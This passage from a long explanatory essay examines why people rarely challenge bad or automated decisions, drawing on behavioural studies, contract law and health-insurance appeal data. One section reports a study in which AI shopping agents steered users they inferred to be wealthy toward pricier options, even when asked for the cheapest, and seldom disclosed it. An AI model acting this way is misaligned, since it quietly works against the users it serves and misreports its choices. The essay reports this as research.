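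Only the second of those results is really about trust. A participant who sees the mistake but doesn't bother to fix it behaves just like one who never sees it. So this experiment is partly further evidence that small amounts of effort matter, in a setting where participants had little else at stake.

Older research on aviation and monitoring tasks distinguishes two mistakes. People overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or they follow the system's incorrect advice. A worker who accepts incorrect pay calculated by scheduling software makes the first mistake. Her payslip shows no warning, so she doesn't check it for errors.

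Relying on a system can also weaken people's ability to check it. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. In another study, people who used a chatbot to help them write ended up with opinions closer to those it suggested.

These findings probably don't carry over very far to someone who receives a bad decision. The participants were using AI to help with a task and had no particular reason to want it to be wrong, whereas a patient with a $350 bill does. Automation bias also varies with the task, the design of the screen and how accountable people feel. It is a good explanation of why people don't check a total that looks plausible, but it doesn't explain well why they don't challenge a refusal they already resent.

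### Bad offers from a machine

People can also accept an offer they know is bad, and the source of the offer appears to matter. The classic evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, say $10, and a second player accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept $1, but people often turn down low offers.

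Sanfey and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, had 19 people respond to offers that they believed came either from other people or from a computer. The participants refused unfair offers from people more often than the same offers from the computer. The usual interpretation is that someone who refuses $2 is willing to lose the money to punish greed, but sees no point in punishing a computer.

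Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2023) found a similar pattern in shopping when they compared people's responses to offers from an AI agent and a human one in *Bad News? Send an AI. Good News? Send a Human*. When the offer was worse than expected, people were more likely to buy, and more satisfied, if it came from the AI. When it was better than expected, they responded more warmly to the human. The researchers argue that people see weaker intentions behind an AI's offer, so they neither blame it for greed nor credit it with kindness. When the AI was made to seem more human, people saw stronger intentions in it. The researchers were uneasy about firms using AI to overcome customers' resistance to bad offers.

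The appeal rule can include a customer's anger at greed. Suppose she has a $100 complaint, thinks she has an even chance of winning, and values the bother of complaining at $70. Her expected gain is only $50, so she doesn't complain. Now suppose she is angry enough that she would pay $25 to stop a greedy salesman from getting away with it. Complaining is then worth $75 to her, so she does it. If the same offer comes from software that she thinks has no motives, complaining is worth only $50 again, and she doesn't complain.

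Nudniks, the people who complain even when it isn't worth their while, may keep firms honest for everyone else. There may be fewer of them if they see nobody to be angry with. The customer is right that the software isn't greedy, but she overlooks the company that chose the software's goal and keeps the money, whether a person or a machine makes the offer.

None of these experiments measured complaints or appeals, so we can only infer from people's acceptance of poor prices that they would also leave wrong denials unchallenged. The two situations differ, since a buyer can walk away from a poor price.

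### People who distrust algorithms

Many studies have found that people are reluctant to rely on algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose whether their payment would depend on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. But in *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

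Several conditions help explain why these results differ. One is whether people have seen the algorithm fail. Another is whose judgement they compare it with. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when people weighed its estimate against their own. It was also weaker among people with expertise in forecasting. The type of task also matters. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective. This suggests that people would readily accept a calculated total but resent an automated judgement of whether they needed treatment.

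*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This casts doubt on the hope that override rights will make people more vigilant. The moderation experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues found no such increase in acceptance, perhaps because people who appeal can only ask somebody else to change the result, whereas the forecasters could change it themselves.

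People who distrust a decision do not always object to it. In the Commonwealth Fund's survey, nearly nine in ten people with a denial blamed their insurer for it, but only about half appealed. Algorithm aversion shows up in experiments because participants can choose a human instead. Insured patients usually have no such choice, and those who think their insurer is dishonest may think the same of its appeals department.

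### When the agent is the user's own

An AI agent that shops for its user could remove some of these obstacles, because it can easily compare 200 offers. But its recommendation is another automated decision that the user may not check. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested whether such agents recommend more expensive products to people they infer to be wealthy.

They invented 32 users, all named Alex, who differed in finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each of the five attributes had two settings, and the 32 users covered every combination, so the researchers could isolate the effect of money. Each Alex made a request that gave away nothing about income, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago". The agent then recommended five options from a fixed catalogue of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes. Sellers couldn't change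 their prices, so any difference had to come from the agent's selection. The team ran 325,000 trials on 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families, and measured the gap

Δ = E[p | wealthy] − E[p | financially troubled]

where p is the average price of the recommended options and E is the average over trials.

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users than to others in every category with reliable results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps overall, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. GPT-5.5 had the smallest among the more capable models, at $92 and $122. Averaged over the categories, the gap was 0.85 standard deviations of price for Opus and 0.26 for GPT-5.5. Compared with an agent that knew nothing about the user, personal information raised the recommended prices for wealthy users more than it lowered them for the others.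 The average recommended flight cost $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for the others, and insurance cost $172 a month more and $14 less.

A gap like this need not hurt anyone. A rich traveller may well prefer a direct flight in a better seat, and the more expensive insurance plans tended to have lower deductibles (the amount a patient pays before cover begins). The trials in which the user asked for the cheapest option are more telling, because the cheapest flights in the catalogue were the same for everybody, so personal taste can't easily explain any gap. In these trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to the others, a gap of $208. The gap shrank to about $20 for GPT-5 and Opus 4.8. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that an agent may read "cheapest" as cheapest for someone like this user.

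Stating a maximum price worked better, bringing the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hiding the user's financial details also cut the flight gaps, from between $92 and $198 to at most $17. But hiding other details could have the opposite effect. GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew by 40% after the researchers blocked information about the user's job. An agent with no user profile could also infer the user's wealth from email. Opus 4.8 had a flight gap of $248 after opening two messages, but only $59 after reading the whole inbox, probably because those two messages were about money.

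A real user would struggle to notice these effects because the agents rarely mentioned that a cheaper option existed or that the user's wealth had affected the choice. A wealthy Alex sees five reasonable flights with reasons given, and would have to compare them with a poorer Alex's results to find anything odd. People delegate a purchase so that they don't have to search through the options themselves.

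The users were invented, each made a single request, and nobody bought anything, so the trials don't show how much money real people lose. They also don't show that the behaviour is inevitable. GPT-5-nano found the financial information but hardly used it, and the assistants in Huang and Xiao's simulated car-rental market saved their users money by cancelling an unwanted add-on. That task was narrow and easy to check, though, whereas a request like "Find me a flight" gives the agent much more discretion. No seller in these trials asked for the steering, but a real seller would still gain from it, so users can be exploited this way without anyone intending it.

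### Who objects least

Poor and rich people challenge unexpected medical bills at similar rates, but their reasons for not challenging them differ. Gupta's figures for 2023 compare household incomes with the federal poverty line.

| Household income | Challenged the bill | Non-challengers unsure of the right | Non-challengers with no time | Non-challengers who thought the amount too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
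| Under 2 times the poverty line | 46% | 58% | 16% | 22% |
| 2 to 4 times | 42% | 55% | 28% | 26% |
| Over 4 times | 48% | 45% | 36% | 41% |

Richer people more often decide that the money isn't worth the trouble of challenging a decision, while poorer people more often don't know they have a choice. The same bill can also matter more to a poorer household, which may need the money for groceries.

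Insurers' records show more inequality. UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials* describes research by Michal Horný and colleagues on 51,299 denied claims from 2017 to 2019. Low-income patients and their doctors were less likely to challenge a denial than those with household incomes above $50,000, and they won less often. OR Manager puts the share of denials overturned at about 48% for low-income households and 52% for those above $100,000, which is a small difference.

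The records don't show whether the patient or the doctor's office made the challenge, which may be why their results differ from the survey's. Poor patients may complain as much as anyone but have doctors with less capacity to pursue a claim. Weinreb and Landon's study of 234 million claims from 2019 fits this explanation. Insurers initially denied 13.6% of claims by value from the doctors and other professionals who treat the most low-income patients, compared with 9.2% from the rest. They later paid a smaller share of what they had denied to the first group (46.2% against 51.3%). Inpatient hospital claims followed the same pattern, but hospitals serving poorer patients recovered more on outpatient claims. Weaker billing departments are one possible cause, but Weinreb and Landon also consider weak bargaining power with insurers, patients who move in and out of coverage, and claims that deserved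 refusal.

Race made little difference in Gupta's survey, where between 43% and 49% of each racial group challenged an unexpected bill. In the records, patients from historically marginalised groups were generally less likely to contest a denial but more likely to succeed when they did. Horný and colleagues suggest that some of them may have contested only the denials that were plainly wrong. If so, their higher success rate implies that they left more of the arguable denials unchallenged. Black and Hispanic patients also got smaller average reductions than white patients.

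The groups that contest less in the records are also denied more often. Preventive care is supposed to be free, but *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* found that insurers denied 2.11% of claims for it from the poorest households and 1.02% from the richest. The rate was 1.13% for white patients, 2.04% for Black patients, 2.44% for Hispanic patients and 2.72% for Asian patients.

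Horný found no link between patients' education and how likely they were to contest a denial. In KFF's survey, college graduates were more likely than others to have trouble understanding what their insurance covers (43% against 31%), possibly because more of them have private plans, which are complicated and keep changing.

Among people who didn't challenge a bill, 60% of those aged 19 to 34 weren't sure they had the right to, compared with 45% of those aged 50 to 64. The younger group was also about twice as likely to say they didn't have time.

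Sicker people are more likely to have a claim denied. Pollitz and colleagues found that 27% of people with more than ten medical visits in a year had a denied claim, compared with 14% of those with fewer than three. They worry that many of these patients are too ill to fight a denial. This is plausible, but the survey figures they give don't compare how often sick and healthy people appeal.

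## How are contract terms reshaped around people who do not object?

Almost nobody who accepts a standard-form contract reads it. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies to see who opened the licence agreement. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 did, and most of those read only a small part of it. Shoppers can easily pull up licences online to compare them, so Bakos and colleagues think the work of reading and understanding them puts people off.

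In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler used browsing records to show that making a software licence more prominent had little effect on how many people read it. The few who did read it were just as likely to buy the software when the terms were one-sided. Both findings weaken the case that careful readers will keep contracts fair, although people may read a mortgage more closely than a software licence.

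### Why unread terms get worse

Suppose a company makes $20 on each sale. It is thinking of adding a harsh term, such as no refunds after 14 days even for faulty goods, which would save it $2 per customer and cost each customer $5 on average. A share s of customers read the term and shop elsewhere. The company gains from the term if

2(1 − s) > 20s

which means that s must be below about 9%. That is close to the 10% of customers who, in Senator Douglas's view, could police the market. If only two customers in 1,000 read the term and leave, the company saves almost $2 per customer and loses 4 cents in sales.

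The harsh term is also wasteful, because customers lose $5 so that the company can save $2. Both the company and its customers would be better off with the milder term and a price $3 higher, but a rival would struggle to sell this deal to people who see only the price. A company can end up with harsh terms without planning to, because its lawyers add a protective sentence after each dispute and customers never give them a reason to remove one.

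A contract term that nobody read at signing can still matter when something goes wrong. *Consumer Contracts in Action* (Furth-Matzkin, 2021) describes a survey of 200 tenants, most of whom relied mainly on their lease for information about their rights. Leases often contained terms that a court would be unlikely to enforce, including terms on late fees, deposits, and repairs for which the landlord is legally responsible. In experiments, people who read a lease with an unenforceable disclaimer were more likely to bear costs that legally fall on the landlord. The disclaimer also discouraged them from looking up their rights online, and misled even those who did.

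Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, found something similar when a salesperson lied and the small print contradicted the lie. Most participants thought it unfair to hold the customer to the contract but assumed the law would do so. The small print lowers q in the appeal rule, the customer's estimate of her chances. A landlord can therefore save money with a clause that no court would uphold, as long as tenants believe it is binding.

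### Strict on paper, lenient in practice

Firms often don't enforce their harshest terms. A bank waives a late fee for a customer who forgot one payment, and an airline rebooks someone who missed a flight because of a motorway accident. Bebchuk and Posner (2006) defend this practice in *One-Sided Contracts in Competitive Consumer Markets*, arguing that one-sided terms can make sense even in a competitive market where customers understand what they are signing, because courts can't observe everything that matters.

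A shop may be willing to refund an honest customer who has lost her receipt, but not a man who has worn a coat to a wedding and wants his money back. If the shop promised refunds to everyone acting in good faith, he could claim one too, and a court would struggle to tell the two apart. So the shop requires a receipt and lets its staff make exceptions. The honest customer has to trust the shop to make one for her, but the shop has a reputation to protect and the man doesn't. If one buyer in 20 would abuse a written right to a $60 refund, the strict policy saves the shop an average of $3 per sale, which it may pass on in lower prices.

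On this view, a harsh term is not in itself evidence of exploitation. Furth-Matzkin's fieldwork supports the factual part of the argument, since many shops accepted returns that their written policies allowed them to refuse, some straight away and others after a complaint. The argument is weaker for customers who read the policy, believe it and never try to return the item, since they may be just as honest as those who get refunds.

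Becher and Zarsky (2019), in *Minding the Gap*, are more suspicious of leniency. They argue that it can distort people's understanding of their contracts and may sometimes be manipulative. For example, a traveller who has read online that an airline always waives a certain fee may take this to be the actual agreement, although the airline can still charge her. Becher and Zarsky ask whether a firm that has deliberately and consistently ignored a term should be able to enforce it.

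They also expect strong, well-informed customers to get leniency while weaker ones are held to the written contract. This is central to the disagreement because Bebchuk and Posner rely on reputation to make firms behave well. If a firm knows whose opinion can hurt it, its concern for its reputation protects only those customers.

### Who gets the exceptions

Padi's *Contractual Inequality* studies who gets lenient treatment on US mortgages, where most borrowers sign the same standard terms. Once a borrower is several months behind, the lender can foreclose (take the home or sell it to recover the debt), reduce the payments, or wait. In monthly records of 36.7 million loans made between 2000 and 2008, borrowers fell at least four months behind on nearly 2.5 million. Of these delinquent loans, 42% never ended in foreclosure.

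To see whether the neighbourhood mattered, she estimated a regression of this form:

Y = βH + γX + state and time effects + error

Y is 1 if the loan avoided foreclosure and 0 if it didn't. H is 1 if the average income in the borrower's zip code is above $100,000. X contains the borrower's credit score and loan features such as size and interest rate. The estimate of β was 0.033, so a borrower with a 42% chance of avoiding foreclosure in an ordinary area would have about a 45.3% chance in a rich one. The gap was still 2.8 percentage points after Padi accounted for local house prices and transfers of the loan to another servicer (the company that collects the payments).

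The difference of 3.3 percentage points is small, but foreclosure is expensive. About 2 million of the loans in default were outside the rich areas, so the difference amounts to about 66,000 foreclosures. At roughly $80,000 each, they cost over $5 billion for the whole period, or more than $500 million a year.

Padi doubts that credit risk explains the gap, since she compared borrowers with similar credit scores. She suggests that people in rich areas may be better at negotiating or quicker to answer letters. This is plausible, but the records don't show who phoned the lender or what they asked for. Her measure also counts any loan that didn't end in foreclosure as a success. Some of those borrowers could have caught up with money from relatives, and people in rich areas probably have more relatives with money. A transfer to another servicer was a far stronger predictor than the neighbourhood,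 raising the estimated chance of avoiding foreclosure by 60 percentage points.

*Discriminatory Enforcement of Consumer Contracts* (Furth-Matzkin, 2022) avoided some of these problems by having everyone make the same request. Nineteen testers, nine Black and ten white, tried to return about 200 unworn items of clothing to 59 shops in Chicago. They were similar in age, dressed alike and followed the same script. Every shop required a receipt, and none of the testers had one.

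| Immediate response | White testers | Black testers |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 9% | 2% |
| Any concession (refund, store credit or exchange) | 74% | 59% |

The gap grew after the testers asked to speak to a manager. All of them asked, so silence can't explain it, and telling people to speak up would not give them equal treatment, at least where staff have this much discretion. With only 19 testers, differences in their manner could have affected the size of the gap, but could not easily explain its consistency. The published version, *Racial Discrimination in Retailers’ Willingness to Accept Returns* (Furth-Matzkin, 2025), reports that white women did best and that interviews with shop staff pointed to assumptions linking race with status and expected behaviour.

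The pattern also appears outside American shops. Furth-Matzkin's *Banning Contractual Performance Discrimination* cites a study with more than 1,500 observations in which Australian bus drivers were twice as likely to let white passengers ride free as Black passengers. People, not software, made these decisions. Software that applied the written terms to everyone would remove the clerk's bias, but also the exceptions that most of the testers in Chicago received.

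### Firms that can spot a complainer

Arbel and Shapira (2020), in *Theory of the Nudnik*, describe how "nudniks", customers who complain, can protect those who stay silent. News of a problem reaches other customers through reviews, the press, regulators or a lawsuit, and may also reach managers who didn't know about it.

Arbel and Shapira worry that data on customers will weaken this protection. As Furth-Matzkin summarises their argument in *The Distributive Impacts of Nudnik-based Activism*, sellers can track how often a customer has complained, how likely she is to do so again and how many people would hear about it. Some scores of a customer's value to the firm include the chance that she will bad-mouth it. The seller can then quietly refund her before anyone else learns of the problem, bury her review under favourable ones, or refuse to deal with her. Some Airbnb hosts, for instance,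 turn away guests who tend to leave bad reviews.

Furth-Matzkin replies that it matters who the nudniks are. In a survey of 1,215 American consumers published in 1975, those who acted on a bad purchase were younger, better educated and better paid than those who did nothing. A study of more than 24,000 complaints made to a Wisconsin business bureau between 1994 and 2006 also linked complaints to higher household income. If firms treat likely complainers better, the benefits would go mostly to people who are already well off. A former clerk at an expensive rug shop near Chicago told Furth-Matzkin that he sometimes waived the $100 delivery fee for customers who asked. He said they were mostly white baby boomers, and that his Black customers, some of them wealthy, didn't usually ask.

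Public complaints may not benefit all customers equally either. Better-off customers are more likely to find and use reviews, and a firm may fix what its complainers care about. If the guests who complain most dislike the gym, a hotel could buy new treadmills and leave its cancellation fee unchanged.

The link between income and complaining is less clear for bills that are hard to ignore. In Gupta's survey, poor and rich Americans challenged unexpected medical bills at similar rates. Much of the evidence that richer people complain more comes from shopping, where they may also have bought more things that could go wrong.

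There is good evidence that firms make exceptions, and reasonable evidence that they make them more often for some groups than others. The claim that firms decide who gets an exception by predicting who will complain is more speculative. Neither Padi's loan records nor the returns in Chicago include such predictions, so they can't show that predictions caused the unequal treatment.

### Terms written for one person

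A firm that can predict how customers behave could also give them different contracts. Artigot Golobardes (2022), in *Algorithmic Personalisation of Consumer Transactions and the Limits of Contract Law*, describes how AI could tailor a contract's terms and remedies to an individual and keep adjusting them as new data comes in. This describes what the technology makes possible and is not evidence that firms do it.

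Tailored terms could help people who rarely use their rights. Suppose free returns cost a shop $10 for each customer who uses them, and half of its customers do. If everyone pays the same price, the shop adds $5 to every bill, so customers who never return anything subsidise those who do. Artigot Golobardes argues that poorer customers tend to pay this subsidy. A shop that could identify the customers who pay it might remove their right to free returns and charge them $5 less.

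The shop might also remove the right and keep the $5. A customer who doesn't read the terms couldn't tell the difference, and she could no longer find out from her neighbour's contract. Nudniks would also help other customers less, because a complaint about one person's terms reveals little about anyone else's. Artigot Golobardes concludes that neither uniform nor personalised contracts are good or bad in themselves. For customers who don't object, a lot depends on whether competition forces the shop to pass on the saving.

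### When customers have AI too

In *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, David Hoffman asks how firms will rewrite their contracts if huge numbers of customers start using AI to write their complaints. Svetlana, a New York tenant, complained that her building's laundry machines had been broken for two years. Days later, her landlord raised her rent from $1,389 to $1,395. She used ChatGPT to write a letter that cited the city's rent rules and called the increase retaliation, and she got the machines fixed.

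Contracts may become more detailed. If customers can easily challenge any ambiguity, firms have a reason to define every term and spell out every exclusion. AI also makes this easier, since a firm can use a model to look for weaknesses in a draft, as a difficult customer would.

Firms could also do the opposite and make their terms vaguer, because a clear exclusion gives customers who use AI something definite to challenge. Under a vague standard, such as "reasonable wear and tear", the dispute depends on facts that the customer may not have. Hoffman guesses that firms will combine the two approaches, making their grounds for refusal vaguer and their procedures stricter, with short deadlines, notice requirements and more paperwork.

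A clause on rental deposits shows how these predictions differ. The wording here is invented.

| Version | When the landlord may keep money | How the tenant disputes it |
|---|---|---|
| Old | For damage beyond ordinary wear and tear | In writing |
| More detailed | From a list of 60 charges, such as $150 for a carpet stain wider than 5 cm, less 10% for each year of the carpet's age | In writing, within 30 days |
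| Hoffman's prediction | For whatever the landlord reasonably judges necessary to restore the flat | Within 7 days, on the landlord's form, with a repair quote and dated photographs from moving in and moving out |

Suppose the landlord keeps $400 of a tenant's deposit because of a 3 cm stain on an eight-year-old carpet. Under the old clause, the tenant can argue that a small mark on an old carpet is ordinary wear, and an AI could help her argue this well. Under the detailed clause, she only has to measure the stain to show that it is too small to count, and even a 6 cm stain on that carpet would cost her just $30. The detailed clause won't always favour the tenant, because a 6 cm mark on a new carpet would cost her $150 even if it came out with soap.

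Under the clause Hoffman predicts, the tenant has to show that the landlord's judgement was unreasonable, perhaps without knowing what the cleaner charged or what the carpet looked like before she arrived. She also needs a photograph from the day she moved in, because even a well-written letter from an AI can't make up for not having one.

The strict procedure would also be hard to spot in the landlord's figures. Suppose the landlord wrongly keeps $400 from each of 100 tenants, and 30 of them object. Under the old clause, 20 of the 30 win. Under the new one, 18 miss the deadline or lack a document, and 8 of the remaining 12 win. The landlord keeps $36,800 instead of $32,000, but if the landlord counts only objections that met the requirements, the reversal rate is two-thirds in both cases.

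The 70 tenants who never object lose $28,000 under either clause. The detailed clause could help them a little, because a regulator or tenants' group could compare the landlord's deductions with the list of charges without waiting for a complaint. An outsider can't easily check whether a landlord's judgement was reasonable.

Hoffman's prediction has some weaknesses. AI is good at tracking deadlines and filling in forms, and Hoffman thinks this may be the biggest help it gives consumers. Courts might also refuse to enforce the strict procedure under a doctrine called estoppel, which can stop someone from insisting on a right after leading the other side to believe they wouldn't. For example, a landlord who had always accepted late emails might be unable to insist on the procedure. But a tenant would probably need a lawyer to argue this, and many tenants would believe the clause and give up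 before then.

A reader commenting on Hoffman's article points out that detailed contracts have their own weakness, since every added term gives an AI another possible ambiguity or another clause that might conflict with the rest. Hoffman also expects customers' opinions of a firm to put some limit on how long its contracts get.

To show that firms are already responding, Hoffman quotes an insurance lawyer who expects more courts to dismiss cases on procedural grounds. This is another prediction, and Hoffman gives no example of a contract that has changed in this way. He does document a change in how firms write to customers. Allstate's 23,000 claims agents send about 50,000 messages a day, and AI now writes nearly all of them for the agents to check. This shows that firms are using AI in disputes, but not that they are rewriting their terms because customers use it.

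Hoffman also worries that the law will start to assume that a reasonable consumer has AI help. A court might then be less sympathetic to someone who missed an exclusion that a chatbot would have pointed out. That would leave people who don't use these tools worse off, even if their contracts stayed the same.

### Making an objection cost more or achieve less

A firm can also discourage objections without changing its grounds for refusal or its deadlines. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and often bars customers from combining their claims. Suppose a company overcharges 10,000 customers by $40 each. A class action, in which one customer sues on behalf of all, could recover up to $400,000 before legal fees, including money for people who never noticed the charge. If each customer has to go to arbitration alone and 50 do, they recover $2,000 and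 the company keeps $398,000.

Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than court for people who bring claims. It mainly hurts people who don't, because they can no longer benefit from somebody else's case. Arbel and Shapira therefore include mandatory arbitration among the rules that should be reconsidered if nudniks are to keep protecting other customers.

A discount for quick payment works differently, by making it risky to object. Suppose a company charges someone $300 but will accept $180 within 14 days. She thinks she has an even chance of getting the charge cancelled. Without the discount, contesting it would be worth up to $150 of trouble to her. If contesting means losing the discount, she has to compare a certain payment of $180 with an average payment of $150, so it is worth no more than $30 of trouble. The appeal rule then becomes

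qv − d > c

where v is the full charge and d is the discount she would lose. With these figures, anyone who puts her chances below 40% should pay, even if contesting takes no effort at all.

The discount is legitimate when people owe the money, since it saves the company the cost of collecting it. But the company can offer it without penalising people who object. If it keeps the $180 price open while it considers her case, she pays $90 on average, so contesting is worthwhile if she values the time and effort it takes at less than $90.

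## What do appeals show in health insurance?

Many American health insurers have to report how often they refuse care and how often patients appeal, so researchers can count the people who don't object. The most complete figures cover Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now serve more than half of people in Medicare. The government pays each plan a set amount per member, so a plan usually saves money when it refuses treatment.

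### Asking before treating

Under prior authorization, a doctor or hospital needs the insurer's approval before treating a patient, or the insurer may not pay. In traditional Medicare, the doctor usually treats the patient first and then sends a bill, which Medicare may check. According to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, insurers rarely required prior authorization before the 1980s. When it became more common in the late 1980s, they mostly negotiated with doctors over expensive cases and refused only 1 to 2% of requests.

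99% of Medicare Advantage members need approval for some services, usually costly ones such as hospital stays, nursing-facility stays and chemotherapy. Requiring approval can stop unnecessary treatment, which is the reason insurers give for it.

Insurers use software at several points in the process. Senate staff obtained company documents describing a UnitedHealthcare model that separated requests it could approve automatically from those that needed a person. Another UnitedHealthcare tool pointed the reviewing doctor or nurse to relevant evidence in the file, which cut six to ten minutes from each review. A third tool, nH Predict, comes from naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealthcare's parent company. It forecasts how many days of care a patient leaving hospital will need by comparing her with similar past patients.

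Insurers consistently told the Senate staff that their software can only approve requests, and that any refusal on medical grounds is made by a doctor. But a doctor who sees only the requests the software didn't approve may suspect that something is wrong with them. At CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, reviewers could see the software's recommendations, although the company said it did not direct them to look.

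### Few appeals, many reversals

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7%). A partial denial might approve 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. These figures come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

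The averages combine companies with very different rates. CVS members appealed 19.9% of denials, while members of Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, appealed 1.6%. Kaiser reversed 51% of appealed denials, and Centene, which denied more requests than most insurers, reversed 95.5%.

Medicare doesn't collect data on which treatments insurers refuse most, so KFF can't report it. The inspector general of the US health department asked 19 insurers for data on requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. In June 2024 the insurers denied 12% of these requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026).

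NaviHealth handled half of all the requests. It denied 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. Insurers and contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled care for people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11% for everyone else. HHS OIG asked Medicare to find out why.

Appeals succeed much less often for other kinds of care. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, a companion HHS OIG report on the same 19 insurers, reports that they reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term hospitals and 43% for intensive rehabilitation. The rate for rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86% across insurers.

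Patients who buy their own insurance on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, almost never appeal denied claims. Insurers there denied about 85 million claims from in-network doctors and hospitals in 2024. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that patients appealed about 263,000 of these denials, or 0.3%, and that insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered. Only about 5,900 cases went on to an independent reviewer.

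Marketplace insurers don't necessarily decide more carefully. Their figures cover bills for care that patients had already received, and only 5% of the recorded reasons for denial concerned medical necessity. Another 25% were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and 13% were for services that the plan excludes. KFF doesn't count a claim as denied if a doctor's office corrects it and the insurer then pays, so many of the mistakes that are easiest to fix are left out of the figures before anyone appeals. In Medicare Advantage, the same kind of mistake could show up as a successful appeal.

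The people involved also have different reasons to appeal. Hospital staff with a patient waiting for a nursing-facility bed want an answer within the week, while a marketplace patient who has already had her blood test may face only a small bill.

### How many denials would fall if everyone appealed?

Out of every 1,000 denials in 2024, patients and doctors appealed 115. Insurers reversed about 93 of these and upheld 22. Nobody knows what would have happened to the other 885 if people had appealed them. The denials that people appeal may differ from the rest, so the 80.7% reversal rate doesn't mean that four out of five of all denials are wrong.

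Let a be the appeal rate, r the reversal rate, and u the share of unappealed denials that insurers would have reversed if someone had appealed. The share of all denials that would fall is then:

share = ar + (1 − a)u

The first part is 0.115 × 0.807, or 9.3%. If none of the patients who did not appeal had a winning case, u is 0 and the total is 9.3%. If they all did, u is 1 and the total is 97.8%. The 80.7% figure would be right for all denials only if patients who did not appeal had winning cases at the same rate as those who did.

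The same calculation works for the other two sets of figures.

| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest possible share of all denials | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Nursing-facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Marketplace claims, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

The width of each range is the share of denials that nobody appealed, so a very high reversal rate does little to narrow it. Even with a reversal rate of 95%, the range for nursing facilities is 82 percentage points wide.

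We can narrow the range by assuming that people with stronger cases are more likely to appeal. Patients who didn't appeal would then win no more often than those who did, which lowers the upper limit for Medicare Advantage from 97.8% to 80.7%. This assumption is reasonable but could be wrong. Many people don't appeal because they are ill, busy or unaware that they can, and none of that makes their case weaker.

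There were probably many winnable cases among the denials that people used to leave unchallenged. Patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024, yet the reversal rate stayed above 80% every year. If only the earlier appellants had good cases, the additional appeals should have lowered that rate, unless insurers also started making worse decisions. The growth in appeals is weaker evidence about the denials that still go unappealed.

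Kaiser's members appealed least and won least often. Simple selection doesn't explain this either, because members who rarely appeal might be expected to bring only their best cases and so win more often.

An audit is much more informative than appeals because it doesn't depend on who complains. In 2022 the inspector general published a review of a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019. According to Senate staff, 13% of the denied requests should have been approved. Applied to the whole year, that rate comes to 84,812 requests.

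Combining this with the 2019 appeal rate of 7.5% gives a rough estimate of how many unappealed denials were wrong. If every appealed denial was wrong, those denials account for 7.5 of the 13 percentage points, and about 6% of unappealed denials were wrong. If none of the appealed denials was wrong, the figure is 14%. Both figures are approximate because the audit and KFF's totals don't cover exactly the same denials. Either way, most patients who didn't appeal would have had a correct denial, and the overall error rate would be far below 80%.

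That is only partly reassuring. The audit covered all kinds of care, and the auditors found that stays in post-acute facilities (where patients recover after leaving hospital) were among the most likely to be wrongly refused. The audit was also done before denials for nursing facilities rose sharply at the largest insurer.

Having independent doctors review a random sample of unappealed denials could settle the question for 2024 fairly cheaply. If they reviewed 1,000 and would have reversed 400, the estimate for all denials would be 9.3% + 0.885 × 40%, or about 45%, with a margin of error of roughly 3 points. HHS OIG has recommended that Medicare collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor, which would make it easier to choose which denials to examine. Medicare's administrators neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. They are running a pilot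 this year to collect more detail and expect to extend it to all plans in 2027.

### The case for missing paperwork

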